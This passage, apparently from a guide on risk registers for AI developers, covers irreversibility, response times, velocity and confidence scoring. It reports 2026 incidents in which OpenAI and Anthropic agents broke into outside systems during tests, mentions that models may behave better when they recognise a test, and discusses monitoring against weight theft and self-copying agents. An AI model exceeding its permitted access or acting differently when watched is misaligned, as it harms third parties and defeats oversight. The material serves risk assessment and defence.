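Economists have a more exact reason to care whether a decision is reversible. If people expect to learn something relevant later, an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because it prevents them from acting on what they learn. The value of being able to act on it is called option value, and it exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

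Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would earn 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the developer will learn after the first period that the model will cause a loss of 150 in the second. If the developer can withdraw the model at that point, it avoids the loss and gives up only the second period's earnings. It could also wait, earn nothing in the first period, and release the model in the second only if there has been no bad news.

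| Choice | Result with bad news (10%) | Result without it (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 − 150 = −130 | 20 | 5 |
| Release, and withdraw on bad news | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Wait one period | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing now is worth 19 and waiting is worth 9, so it should release now. If it can't, releasing now is worth only 5, so it should wait. A register that scored the danger before safeguards would list the same likelihood (10%) and impact (150) in both cases, so the board couldn't tell from those two columns that the best choice had changed.

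When using expected values, it is easy to make the mistake of comparing an irrevocable release only with never releasing, and not with waiting. The release is worth 5 on average and never releasing is worth 0, so a developer who compared only those two would go ahead. With these payoffs, an irrevocable release beats never releasing if the chance of bad news is below about 13%, but it beats waiting only if the chance is below about 7%. Between those figures, waiting is the better choice even though the release has a positive expected value.

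Reversibility can also be partial. Suppose withdrawing the model works but leaves some damage or costs something to carry out. The release is then worth 19 minus a tenth of that loss, so it beats waiting as long as the loss is below 100. This is a good reason to score irreversibility by the cost of repair rather than as yes or no.

The example assumes that the developer learns about the danger whether or not it releases the model, perhaps from its own tests or from another company's experience. If only real use would reveal the danger, the developer would learn nothing by waiting. Releasing after the wait would then lose 5 on average (10 − 15), so the developer would never release and would earn 0. The irrevocable release, worth 5, would therefore be better than waiting.

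Real use is sometimes the best way to find problems, as people who favour early deployment often argue, but this supports early release only in a form that the developer can withdraw. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can learn from users and cut off access when something goes wrong. If nothing had gone wrong, it could publish the weights one period later, and in the example this would be worth the full 19.

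### Whether everything is irreversible

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the objection that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A wasted afternoon is gone for good, and so is an extinct species. Precautions also cause irreversible losses. A country that spends money on cutting emissions can't spend it again, and if a patient dies while regulators study a drug, that death is as irreversible as one the drug causes. If every entry in a register is irreversible, the board can't use the irreversibility column to distinguish between them.

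Sunstein still thought that irreversibility should count when a loss is serious as well as permanent, and he considered option value one good reason to pay to avoid it. For a register, the most practical reply is to measure how much repairing a harm would cost and how long it would take. A smashed refrigerator may be beyond repair, but its owner can replace it by the next day. Under HUDERIA, too, restoring an equivalent situation is enough.

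The part of the objection about delay is harder to dismiss. In the two-period example, waiting costs the developer the first period's earnings. The model already counts that cost, and a large enough one changes the answer. If the release earned 14 per period instead of 10, releasing irrevocably would be worth 13 and waiting 12.6, so the developer should go ahead. An irreversible decision therefore needs a larger expected benefit to justify it, but it can still be the right choice.

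Delay is still easier to reverse than publication, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can never undo a publication. However, whatever people lose during the delay can't be recovered. With a new chatbot, that is mostly revenue and convenience, but delaying a model that finds tumours might cost lives, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any the developer fears causing by release. A fair comparison would score the harm from delay on the same scale as the harm from release.

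### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an illustration, not a standard. It is based on the time and money needed to restore the victims to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

| Level | What repair would take |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a day, out of a team's own budget |
| 2 | Less than a month, out of the company's ordinary budget |
| 3 | Less than a year, with help from reserves or insurance |
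| 4 | More than a year, or more money than the company could find |
| 5 | No amount of time or money would be enough |

If time and money point to different levels, the higher one counts. Duration and withdrawal get their own columns, because a single number would hide them again. With a few more invented details about each entry, the register would look like this:

| Entry | How long the harm lasts | Can anyone restore the victims? | Can the developer withdraw its decision? | Level |
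|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | Weeks | Yes, by paying the refunds | Yes, by switching off the chatbot | 2 |
| B: day-long outage | A day, then months of claims | Yes, by paying for customers' losses | Yes, by undoing the faulty update | 3 |
| C: theft of weights | Permanently, if anyone dies | No | No, once the thieves have a copy | 5 |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | Years | Mostly, by rebuilding systems and paying for losses | Only if the agent has not copied itself elsewhere | 4 |

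The scale separates C and D, which tied on expected loss. D's level depends on the $2 billion consisting of damaged computers and lost business. If the attack closed a hospital and patients died, D would be a 5. A careful scorer would split D into two entries, each with its own likelihood.

The irreversibility scale overlaps with impact because large losses tend to cost more to repair. The levels therefore refer to who could pay rather than to dollar amounts, which reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. The two scores can differ widely in extreme cases. If an agent wipes the only copy of a family's photographs, the impact in dollars is tiny but the irreversibility is 5. If it sends $2 billion to the wrong bank and the bank returns it the next week, the impact before repair is at the top of the scale but the irreversibility is 2.

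Safeguards can lower the level, as backups do in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. For D, the backups that matter belong to the companies under attack, so the developer shouldn't lower the level unless it knows they exist. For C, nothing the developer does after the theft would lower the level. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a design rule for such cases. If a harm is irreversible and exceeds the risk an organisation has agreed to bear, the organisation has to prevent it, because detecting it or planning to reverse it isn't sufficient. The organisation can either deny the agent the relevant permission or send the action through a separate route that no agent controls and that needs its own authorisation.

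The rule follows almost directly from what "irreversible" means, but it makes a level of 5 useful in practice. An owner who proposes better monitoring as the only safeguard for C has not dealt with the risk, unless the monitoring can stop the copying before it finishes.

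## Scoring speed of onset and time to respond

Whether monitoring can stop a theft of model weights depends on how long the copying takes and how long the developer takes to react. Risk managers call the speed at which a risk turns into harm its velocity, or speed of onset. Velocity is not very informative without the response time. A fire that spreads through a building in ten minutes is a small danger if the sprinklers open in one, while a dam that takes a month to fail can still drown people if evacuating them takes two.

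The useful quantity is the response margin:

margin = warning time − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Warning time runs from the first noticeable sign to the last moment when action would still prevent the harm. If responding takes longer than that, safeguards that rely on reaction should not lower the residual score. Aona's template, for example, lowers the likelihood rating for stolen agent credentials partly because of anomaly detection. That reduction is justified only if someone would act on the anomaly before the thief had used the credentials.

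### Velocity in company risk guidance

Velocity has been a register column since at least 2012. Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, included it in guidance for COSO, a joint body of five American accounting, finance and audit associations. They define speed of onset as the time between an event and the point at which the company first feels its effects, and offer this scale:

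| Rating | Speed of onset |
|---|---|
| 5 | Instantaneous or very rapid, with little or no warning |
| 4 | Days to a few weeks |
| 3 | A few months |
| 2 | Several months |
| 1 | A year or more |

The scale has no level for hours, so an attack that takes six hours presumably gets the same score of 5 as one that takes a second, although a team on call might stop the slower one.

The definition also uses the wrong endpoint for a frontier developer. Thieves who took the weights (entry C) might need more than a year to build a weapon, so the company might not be affected until then, and C would score 1. But the developer loses its last chance to prevent the harm when the copying finishes, perhaps a few hours after it starts. C scores 5 if the time is measured to that point.

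Curtis and Carey score readiness in a separate column called vulnerability. A company scores 5 if it has no contingency plans and 1 if it rehearses them regularly. The margin depends on both speed and readiness, but the vulnerability scale has no unit of time, so nobody can subtract one from the other. A company that regularly rehearses a plan scores 1 even if the plan takes two days to carry out, which is too slow against a six-hour attack.

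They do not multiply by velocity either. They first rank the risks, for instance by impact times likelihood, and then review the order using speed of onset and other considerations. Like Krisper, they consider ratings unsuitable for arithmetic, and they treat any product of ratings as only a preliminary ranking.

Internal Auditor's *The velocity of risk* defines velocity more loosely, as the "speed or ferocity" of events. Ferocity sounds a lot like impact, which already has its own column, so a scorer using this definition would count impact twice.

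### How long developers took to notice their own agents

Response times are hard to estimate, but some evidence now exists from 2026, when several developers' agents got into other organisations' systems during training or tests.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July. The next day it connected the activity to the breach, which Hugging Face had already made public, and began containment. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

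The response was much slower in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there got to it about 36 hours later. The government announced the breach on 24 September. It also promised to investigate why its own systems had not detected the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for its handling of the response.

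Anthropic's models breached three organisations, the first in April. According to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the company halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three breaches the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

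| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 24 September | up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Earliest of three breaches (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 91 to 120 days |

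The lags are counted from the first day of each event, and Anthropic's are ranges because the exact day in April is uncertain. The table omits Meta and Google because the reports of their breaches don't include how long the breaches went unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, and the Harvard Gazette's count of breaches includes Google's agents.

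In the two slower cases, the developers found the breaches by reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and OpenAI reviewed billions. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done more to check its network logs and transcripts, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The lags therefore depend partly on when a different incident prompted a search, and would probably have been longer without it.

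The sample is skewed in both directions. The table leaves out the quickest responses, because an agent that its developer stops in time never becomes an incident. It also leaves out any breach that nobody has found yet. A developer with records of its own alerts and drills should use those instead. If it has none, these lags are better evidence than the entry owner's guess.

OpenAI also took time to act after detecting a problem. It had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that had compromised an internal service the day before in the same type of test. Responders investigated, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI took the service offline only on 5 July, eight days after the first alert, and only after a second alert. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

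Acting on the decision can also take time. Containment began on 20 July, but OpenAI found another version from the same family of models still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Response margins for C and D

The Hugging Face attack is the closest precedent for an agent that attacks outside systems (entry D). The agents reached the internet on 8 July and the compromise began on 11 July, which gives three days of warning. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the problem and one more to decide and start acting. The margin, warning time minus response time, was therefore 3 − 12 = −9 days.

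The margin for a past incident is the date of the harm minus the date of the response, so it doesn't depend on what counts as the first warning. If the clock starts with the alert on 27 June, the warning lasted 14 days and the response took 23, so the margin is still −9. The starting point matters only for deciding what to fix. Counted from 8 July, almost all of the delay was in detection, but counted from 27 June, most of it came after staff had seen an alert.

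In D, the agent does $2 billion of damage, which might take longer than the Hugging Face breach did. The clock for D should stop when the loss passes $1 billion, the threshold for the top impact category. But an agent can work much faster than in July. Hamit reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, the activity reached 15 outside systems in about an hour before another organisation's security systems stopped it.

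None of these incidents was a theft of weights, so any margin for C is more speculative. The June episode is still relevant because it took place inside the developer's own network, where OpenAI took nine days from the compromise to remove the service. Suppose C's model fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the thieves can copy a billion bits a second. They would finish in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, so a nine-day response would come almost nine days after the copying ended.

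OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes and uses roughly 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. The table shows how such an alert might affect the invented developer if it still needed a day to decide and act, as OpenAI did in July.

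| Entry and circumstances | Warning time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, with July's response | 3 days | 12 days | −9 days |
| D, with a 30-minute alert | 3 days | 24.5 hours | about +2 days |
| D, with a 30-minute alert but damage within an hour | 1 hour | 24.5 hours | about −1 day |
| C, with June's response | 2 hours | 9 days | about −9 days |
| C, with a 30-minute alert | 2 hours | 24.5 hours | about −22 hours |
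| C, with the alert and a limit on outgoing data | 9 days | 24.5 hours | about +8 days |

A faster alert is enough for D only if the attack takes days. For a one-hour attack, the developer would need an automatic cut-off, because people take too long to decide. For C, the most effective step is to slow the theft. If the network limited outgoing data to 10 million bits a second, the copying would take about nine days, and the monitoring would be useful.

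A register could record the margin on a simple scale, which is again only an illustration:

| Margin | Credit for reactive safeguards |
|---|---|
| Negative, or unknown | None |
| Positive, but only on paper | None until a drill confirms it |
| Positive in realistic drills | Yes, in the residual likelihood or impact |

With the June and July response times, neither C nor D gets any credit. Suppose D's inherent likelihood is 5% a year, and its owner claims that a monitoring team would stop four attacks in five. That would reduce the likelihood to 1% and D's score from 10 to 5. But with a margin of −9 days, the team would arrive too late, so the likelihood stays at 5% and the score at 10. D still falls short of the board's threshold of 12, but its score is no longer half what it should be. C already has the lowest likelihood rating, so credit couldn't lower its score, and the loss of credit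 would be visible only if the register also recorded the percentage.

Safeguards that work without anyone having to respond, such as keeping the agent off the internet, can still earn credit. A late response that limits the damage can also earn credit, but only for the part of the loss it would prevent.

### Slow harms that nobody can undo

On the COSO scale, a harm that takes a year or more to develop gets the lowest rating for speed of onset, but some of the worst harms could be that slow. A company or government might gradually take control of the AI systems that courts, armies and newspapers depend on, without any single step looking alarming. The result would be the entrenched power that Grey and Segerie list among the worst outcomes.

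Some registers might use velocity as a third multiplier, giving scores of up to 125. The table applies this to the invented register, with velocity based on the time until the last chance to prevent the harm. It also includes gradual concentration of power for comparison, with an assumed likelihood of 2 and impact of 5.

| Entry | Likelihood × impact | Velocity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | 12 | 5 | 60 |
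| B: day-long outage | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| C: theft of weights | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Gradual concentration of power | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying by velocity makes the ranking worse. The outage moves above D, and the concentration of power comes last, with a sixth of the refund advice's score. Ordinary faults often take effect immediately, so a velocity multiplier tends to move them up the ranking.

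Speed of onset changes the expected loss only if it changes what someone can do about it. A $2 billion loss that nobody can stop is just as large whether it takes an hour or a year. The best argument for a speed multiplier is urgency, since a company with limited staff may sensibly prepare first for whatever could happen fastest. But a review after ranking, as Curtis and Carey propose, can account for urgency without lowering the rank of slow harms.

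Scorers can avoid this problem by using velocity only to test whether reactive safeguards count, because a slow harm can fail that test too. Suppose a concentration of power would take six years to become irreversible, and regulators would need four years to agree that it was happening and three more to pass and enforce a law. The margin would be −1 year, so an owner who wrote "regulators will intervene" as the safeguard would get no credit for it.

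The test is harder to apply to slow harms because people may disagree about when the warning began and when the last chance to act will pass. An owner can easily assume there will be plenty of time. The register should therefore give credit only if the entry names the sign that would trigger a response, the person watching for it and what that person could do. Because the test only removes credit, it can't raise an entry above its inherent score, so a slow and irreversible harm whose inherent score is too low would remain scored too low.

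A yes-or-no test is also crude, because response times vary. If a team stopped the simulated attack in time in three of ten realistic drills, it could reasonably claim to prevent 30% of attacks, which would lower D's likelihood from 5% to 3.5%. There are too few public incidents to estimate this fraction, so a developer that wants to claim a partial reduction has to run the drills.

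## Scoring uncertainty and confidence in the evidence

Even a developer that runs the drills learns less from them than it might expect. If its team stops three of ten simulated attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate (the range that the result does not rule out) runs from about 7% to 65%. Entry D, the agent that attacks outside systems, has an inherent likelihood of 5% a year, so its residual likelihood could be anything from 1.7% to 4.7%. The lower figure gives a rating of 1 and a score of 5, and the higher one gives a rating of 2 and a score of 10, but the register has room for only one rating and score.

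### Likelihood, range and evidence

A low likelihood can be known precisely. A lottery ticket might have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and the organisers know that figure almost exactly. By contrast, the 1% likelihood for theft of the weights (entry C) could plausibly be 0.1% or 10%.

A narrow range can also rest on weak evidence. Five security consultants might all put C between 0.8% and 1.2% because they all read the same article. Evidential confidence describes how good the evidence is, regardless of the estimate or how closely people agree on it.

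The table adds invented ranges and evidence ratings to the invented register.

| Entry | Estimate | Plausible range | Evidence | Score at the estimate | Score at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | 5 times a year | 4 to 6 times | Strong | 12 | 12 |
| B: day-long outage | once a year | 0.7 to 1.3 times | Medium | 9 | 9 |
| C: theft of weights | 1% a year | 0.1% to 10% | Weak | 5 | 10 |
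| D: agent attacks outside systems | 5% a year | 1% to 25% | Weak | 10 | 15 |

Entry D would go to the board if scored at the top of its range, but not if scored at the single figure its owner wrote down. The scores for A and B don't change, because the developer has counted refund complaints and outages for years.

### How other fields record confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has probably the best-known system. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out roughly these steps:

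1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings give a position on a three-by-three grid.
3. If possible, turn that position into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, report only the two ratings.
4. Give a likelihood only if confidence in it is high or very high.
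5. Write down the reasoning so that a reader can trace it.

Confidence on this scale is not a probability. Low confidence in C's 1% doesn't mean that the true figure is probably lower.

An IPCC author would probably stop at step 3 for C and not publish "1% a year". A register can't easily do that, because an entry without a likelihood has no score. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow for quantities that experts know only to within a factor of ten. For these, the author gives the order of magnitude and a level of confidence in it, and C's owner could do the same.

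The IPCC's likelihood terms are less useful for catastrophes. The lowest, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it groups rare events together, as the invented register does. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, cites complaints that authors applied the IPCC's system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its 2015 version has seven likelihood bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts state their confidence separately, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning, and may not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. This avoids sentences such as "we have low confidence that a theft is unlikely", which some readers would take to mean that a theft is likely. A register could apply this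 rule in its description column: "A theft this year is very unlikely. Our confidence in this is low, because nobody has tested the network against a well-funded attacker."

The UK's national risk assessment uses outside experts to challenge the evidence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department that owns a risk is responsible for assessing its likelihood and impact. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes the process. Officials agree on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and the department then fills in a spreadsheet from a central unit. Expert groups on subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards and behavioural science supply evidence and check that departments are objective and consistent.

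A developer could copy the outside challenge, since an entry's owner is a poor judge of their own evidence. Copying the worst-case scenario needs more care, because it excludes highly unlikely variations before anyone scores the risk. For D, officials might choose a $50 million breach because it is closer to what has already happened, and then no one would score the $2 billion breach.

The risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a simpler scheme in 2009, which Aven later developed into ratings of the strength of knowledge behind an estimate. The scorer checks four conditions and rates the knowledge strong if all four hold, weak if one or more clearly fail, and medium otherwise.

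| Condition | A: wrong refund advice | C: theft of weights | D: agent attacks outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions are reasonable | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| There is plenty of reliable data | Yes | No | Some, on breaches but not on catastrophic damage |
| Experts agree | Yes | No | No |
| People understand how the harm comes about | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Strength of knowledge** | **Strong** | **Weak** | **Weak** |

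This is the best fit for a register. A team can fill it in within minutes, and the failed conditions show the owner what evidence to look for. It doesn't help with ranking catastrophic entries against one another, though, because almost all of them will be rated weak. A register should therefore keep the answers to the four questions as well as the overall rating.

Any of these schemes works better if people score separately first. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

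### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose C's owner claims that the likelihood of theft is one in a million a year, because the weights sit behind several independent locks. The claim is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to account for the chance that such an argument is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

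P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The owner has estimated only P(X|A), the likelihood if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, perhaps because one stolen password opens all the locks, and that the likelihood of theft would then be 1%. The total is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the owner's figure, and it raises C's expected loss from $10,000 a year to about $1 million. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the argument's own figure further would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from physics, in which a scientist discussing whether an experiment could cause a disaster spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, far smaller than the chance that any human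 argument is flawed.

To defend one in a million, the owner would need to show that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one is itself below one in a million. If the risk with a flawed argument is 1%, the chance of a flaw has to be below one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues collected evidence that people make mistakes much more often than that:

- One analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
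- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

None of these rates is for security arguments at AI companies. But those arguments are newer and get less outside checking, so it would be surprising if they were a hundred times more reliable than arithmetic done in a hospital.

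The 1% chance of a flaw is easier to estimate in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the theory behind an argument, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. For C, the theory might be that only outside criminals would try to steal the weights. The model might list the routes into the network, and the calculation might multiply failure rates. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculation 99%, the whole argument has about an 85% chance of being sound. An owner who thought 1% was a cautious allowance for error would have to raise it to about 15%.

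A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total falls to about two in a million. Arguments from two consultants who used the same list of attackers would not be independent.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower the likelihood as easily as raise it, but they point out that when an estimate is close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. If an employee used a poor argument to put D at 90% a year, the same formula would lower the figure.

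The formula makes much less difference to moderate estimates. If C's owner had claimed 1%, with a 1% chance that the argument was flawed and a 5% likelihood if it was, the total would be 1.04%. The formula is therefore mainly a check on very low estimates. Its weak point is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. If the risk with a flawed argument were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total in the original example would be only two in a million. A sensible default for P(X|not A) is the likelihood people would have used without the argument.

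### What clean test runs can show

Owners also defend low likelihoods by pointing out that nothing went wrong in testing. Suppose each test run has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that the clean record doesn't rule out at the 95% level, set that chance to 5% and take natural logarithms:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n

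If a system completes n runs without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm per run is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the chance of harm per run could still be as high as 1%, so those runs can't support a claim of lower risk. To support a claim of one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

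The bound applies to a single run, but a register's likelihood covers a year. If the deployed agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, a 1% chance of harm per task would mean about 100 harmful events a year. To show from testing alone that the yearly likelihood is below 1%, the developer would need to lower the bound per task to about one in a million, which takes three million clean runs.

The three breaches by Anthropic's models show that a few hundred clean runs cannot rule out rare breaches. If each breach came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 across the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, and a sample of 300 runs would have had a more than 99% chance of containing no breaches.

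Even three million clean runs would be good evidence only if they resembled real use. Developers often test slight variations of the same task, so 300 runs may contain much less information than 300 independent ones. Real users include attackers who search for inputs that make the system fail, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A run might also look clean only because nobody noticed the harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that watching a model's outputs in a laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave in other environments or interact with other systems.

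Tests can also be harder than real use. Anthropic's breaches happened in tests of hacking ability, and an agent that answers customers' emails has far fewer opportunities to break into anything. A clean record in harder tests can support a lower figure than the rule of three gives. The owner then has to show that the tests were harder, and this argument could be flawed too.

### Two expert panels

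A developer with no data of its own can turn to surveys of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, reports a survey that covers a wide range of AI risks. The team surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

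The experts considered 24 types of risk but gave detailed ratings only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. On the full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, catastrophic means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or harms such as the global collapse of democracy.

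On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, and every risk stayed at 5% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has published much lower figures. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 0.3% for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. These figures come from a survey run in May and June 2026 and described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey counted only events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

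| Estimate | Harm counted | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: weapons and cyberattacks, no new safeguards | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or equivalent | September 2030 | 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues: the same, with pragmatic safeguards | Same | September 2030 | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI catastrophe | More than 10% of people die (over 800 million) | 2030 | 0.3% |
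| Forecasting Research Institute: the same, if AI progress is slow or rapid | Same | 2030 | 0.08% or 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: major AI-driven harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The death toll in the 0.3% question is about 800 times that in the Delphi study, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

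But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. Any event that reached the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or financial losses would also count as "major AI-driven harm" in the other survey, as long as forecasters blamed AI for it. The institute's experts gave such harm a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it came at all. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for all kinds of AI accidents and attacks combined, including those that kill only 50 people. The Delphi panel gave 21% to catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a slightly earlier deadline. Some of the difference could come from harms to rights and democracy, which only the Delphi study counted, but the two groups probably disagree about the risk as well.

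Saeri and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt the higher figures. Their participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than accurate forecasters do.

The format may also have raised the figures. Someone who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, about the same as the highest averages in the study. Another difference is that the Delphi study reports means, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 0.3% and the tenth says 30%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is almost 3.3%. The mean is the better figure for expected loss if each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.

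A scorer who wants a particular result can therefore find a respectable source for it. If the risk is constant, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, and 0.3% between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 is about 0.07% a year. With an impact rating of 5, the higher figure gives a score of 10 and the lower one a score of 5. The choice matters more with the logarithmic scoring described earlier, under which the board sees any entry with an expected loss of $10 million a year or more. The expected loss from C's $10 billion event would be $460 million a year with the higher figure and $7 million with the lower one, so the board would see the entry only if the scorer used the higher figure.

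Neither figure is an estimate for C, because both are about the whole world and C is about one developer's weights. The lower figure is also the likelihood of more than 800 million deaths, so multiplying it by a loss of $10 billion makes no sense. On the Delphi scale, C's dollar loss would not be catastrophic, because $10 billion is the top of the "severe" level. A register should take an entry's likelihood and impact from the same definition and record that definition next to the numbers.

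### Estimating without data

Several groups are trying to produce better estimates than a general survey can. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, want developers to lay out the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimate each one separately. They complain that most published work measures only what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure harm or likelihood.

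For C, a developer might estimate a 20% chance of a serious attempt in a given year, a 25% chance that the thieves get into the network, and a 20% chance that they then copy the weights before anyone stops them. Multiplying these gives 1%. Each step is easier to check than the total, since a security team can test how often hired attackers get in.

Multiplying averages can be misleading when the steps depend on each other, which Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to overlook. Suppose half of the attempts come from petty criminals, who have a 5% chance of getting in and then a 5% chance of copying the weights. The other half come from foreign intelligence services, whose chances are 45% and 35%. The averages are still 25% and 20%, but the chance of success is 8% per attempt instead of 5%, because the attackers who get in are mostly the ones who are more likely to copy the weights.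 C's likelihood then becomes 1.6% a year.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can often work out a plant's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can break a neural network into parts like that. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. For many catastrophic risks, a band of "0.1% to 1%" would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

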